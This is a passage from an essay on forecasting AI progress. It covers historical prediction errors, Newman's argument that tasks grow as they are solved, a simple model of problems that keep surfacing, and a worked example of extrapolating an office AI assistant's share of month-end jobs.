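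The sceptics' record is also mixed. Bar-Hillel (1959) called fully automatic, high-quality translation a dream that would not come true in the foreseeable future. He looked right for a long time, and Macklovitch (1996) still agreed with him in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*. But in 1962 Bar-Hillel also dismissed machines that learn grammar from large amounts of text as pipe dreams. Language models now do this without a child's inborn capacity for language, although they need vastly more text than a child hears. His mistake was to extend a correct judgement of the methods he knew to methods he didn't. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that programs were near the limit of what they could do, and pointed out that none could play even amateur chess. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997.

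More recent forecasts have also erred in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute says that benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In August 2025, tdko noted that *AI 2027* had projected an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of that year, while GPT-5's was only 25 minutes. The best model in METR's table at the end of the year, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. If its success rate fell with task length as GPT-5's did, its 80% horizon was about an hour, well short of the four hours projected.

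### When the task grows as people solve it

In *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, 2023), Newman argues that optimists' predictions are so often early because the full size of some problems becomes clear only gradually. Developers can't take a driverless car onto busy roads and learn about windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane. The car then has to cope with rubbish before it can drive enough miles to encounter many fire engines. No one he knew of had foreseen that people would disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on the bonnet, or that one would drive into wet concrete. Similarly, cancer researchers learned that cancer was many diseases when drugs worked for one patient and failed for another. With AGI, he writes, the finish line "appears to recede almost as quickly" as we approach it. He expected AGI to take decades.

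This seems right about the past, but whether it implies a long wait depends on how fast the task grows. Suppose a project has a list of 10 known problems, and each one solved reveals *q* new problems on average. The total number to solve is

10 + 10*q* + 10*q*² + … = 10 / (1 − *q*)

as long as *q* is below 1. With *q* = 0.5, the 10 problems become 20, and with *q* = 0.9 they become 100. If *q* is 1 or more, the list never gets shorter. Newman's "almost as quickly" amounts to saying that *q* is close to 1, and that is something researchers could measure and not just sense. It can also fall over time. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, years later than the forecasts but well short of never.

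Another answer is that a forecaster who knows about this bias can allow for it now. If every earlier estimate turned out to be half the true figure, she should double the present one once, with no reason to keep doubling it afterwards. Newman's estimate of "decades" was partly such a correction. He also saw the opposite effect. Machines managed chess and the school biology exam sooner than people expected because neither turned out to require general intelligence.

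It also matters whether a new problem was always part of the task or critics added it later. Wet concrete was always part of driving, even though nobody had thought of it, unlike the requirements that Chen and colleagues accuse critics of adding after each success. The simplest safeguard is to write down beforehand what would count as success, and then to say whether that description already covered each later addition.

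### An assistant that does more each quarter

A manager's AI assistant completed 10% of the month-end jobs without help in its first quarter, then 19%, 27% and 34% in the next three. He fits the curve 100 × (1 − e^(−0.105*t*)), with *t* in quarters, which matches all four figures to within half a point and predicts 81% after four years. His deputy tries 60 × (1 − e^(−0.2*t*)). Her curve matches each figure to within about a point, but it predicts 58% after four years and can never exceed 60%.

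More precise figures won't settle the matter, so they look at the jobs themselves. About 60% need only documents already on file. The rest involve phoning a supplier or resolving a disagreement between departments, and nobody has let the assistant try those. They give it the correspondence from 30 old disputes and ask what it would do next. If its proposals are useless in all 30, the deputy's ceiling is the better guess for the present set-up. If eight are good enough to use, the assistant can already do some of the work that her curve rules out.

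They also start a list of everything that stops the assistant from finishing a job. Over the next year they fix 40 of these problems and discover 28 new ones, so each fix reveals an average of 0.7 more. With 30 still on the list, they should expect to fix about 100 more, including ones they have yet to discover, which would take two and a half years at the same pace. If next year's 40 fixes reveal 40 new problems, the list won't get any shorter and they won't be able to estimate when they will finish.
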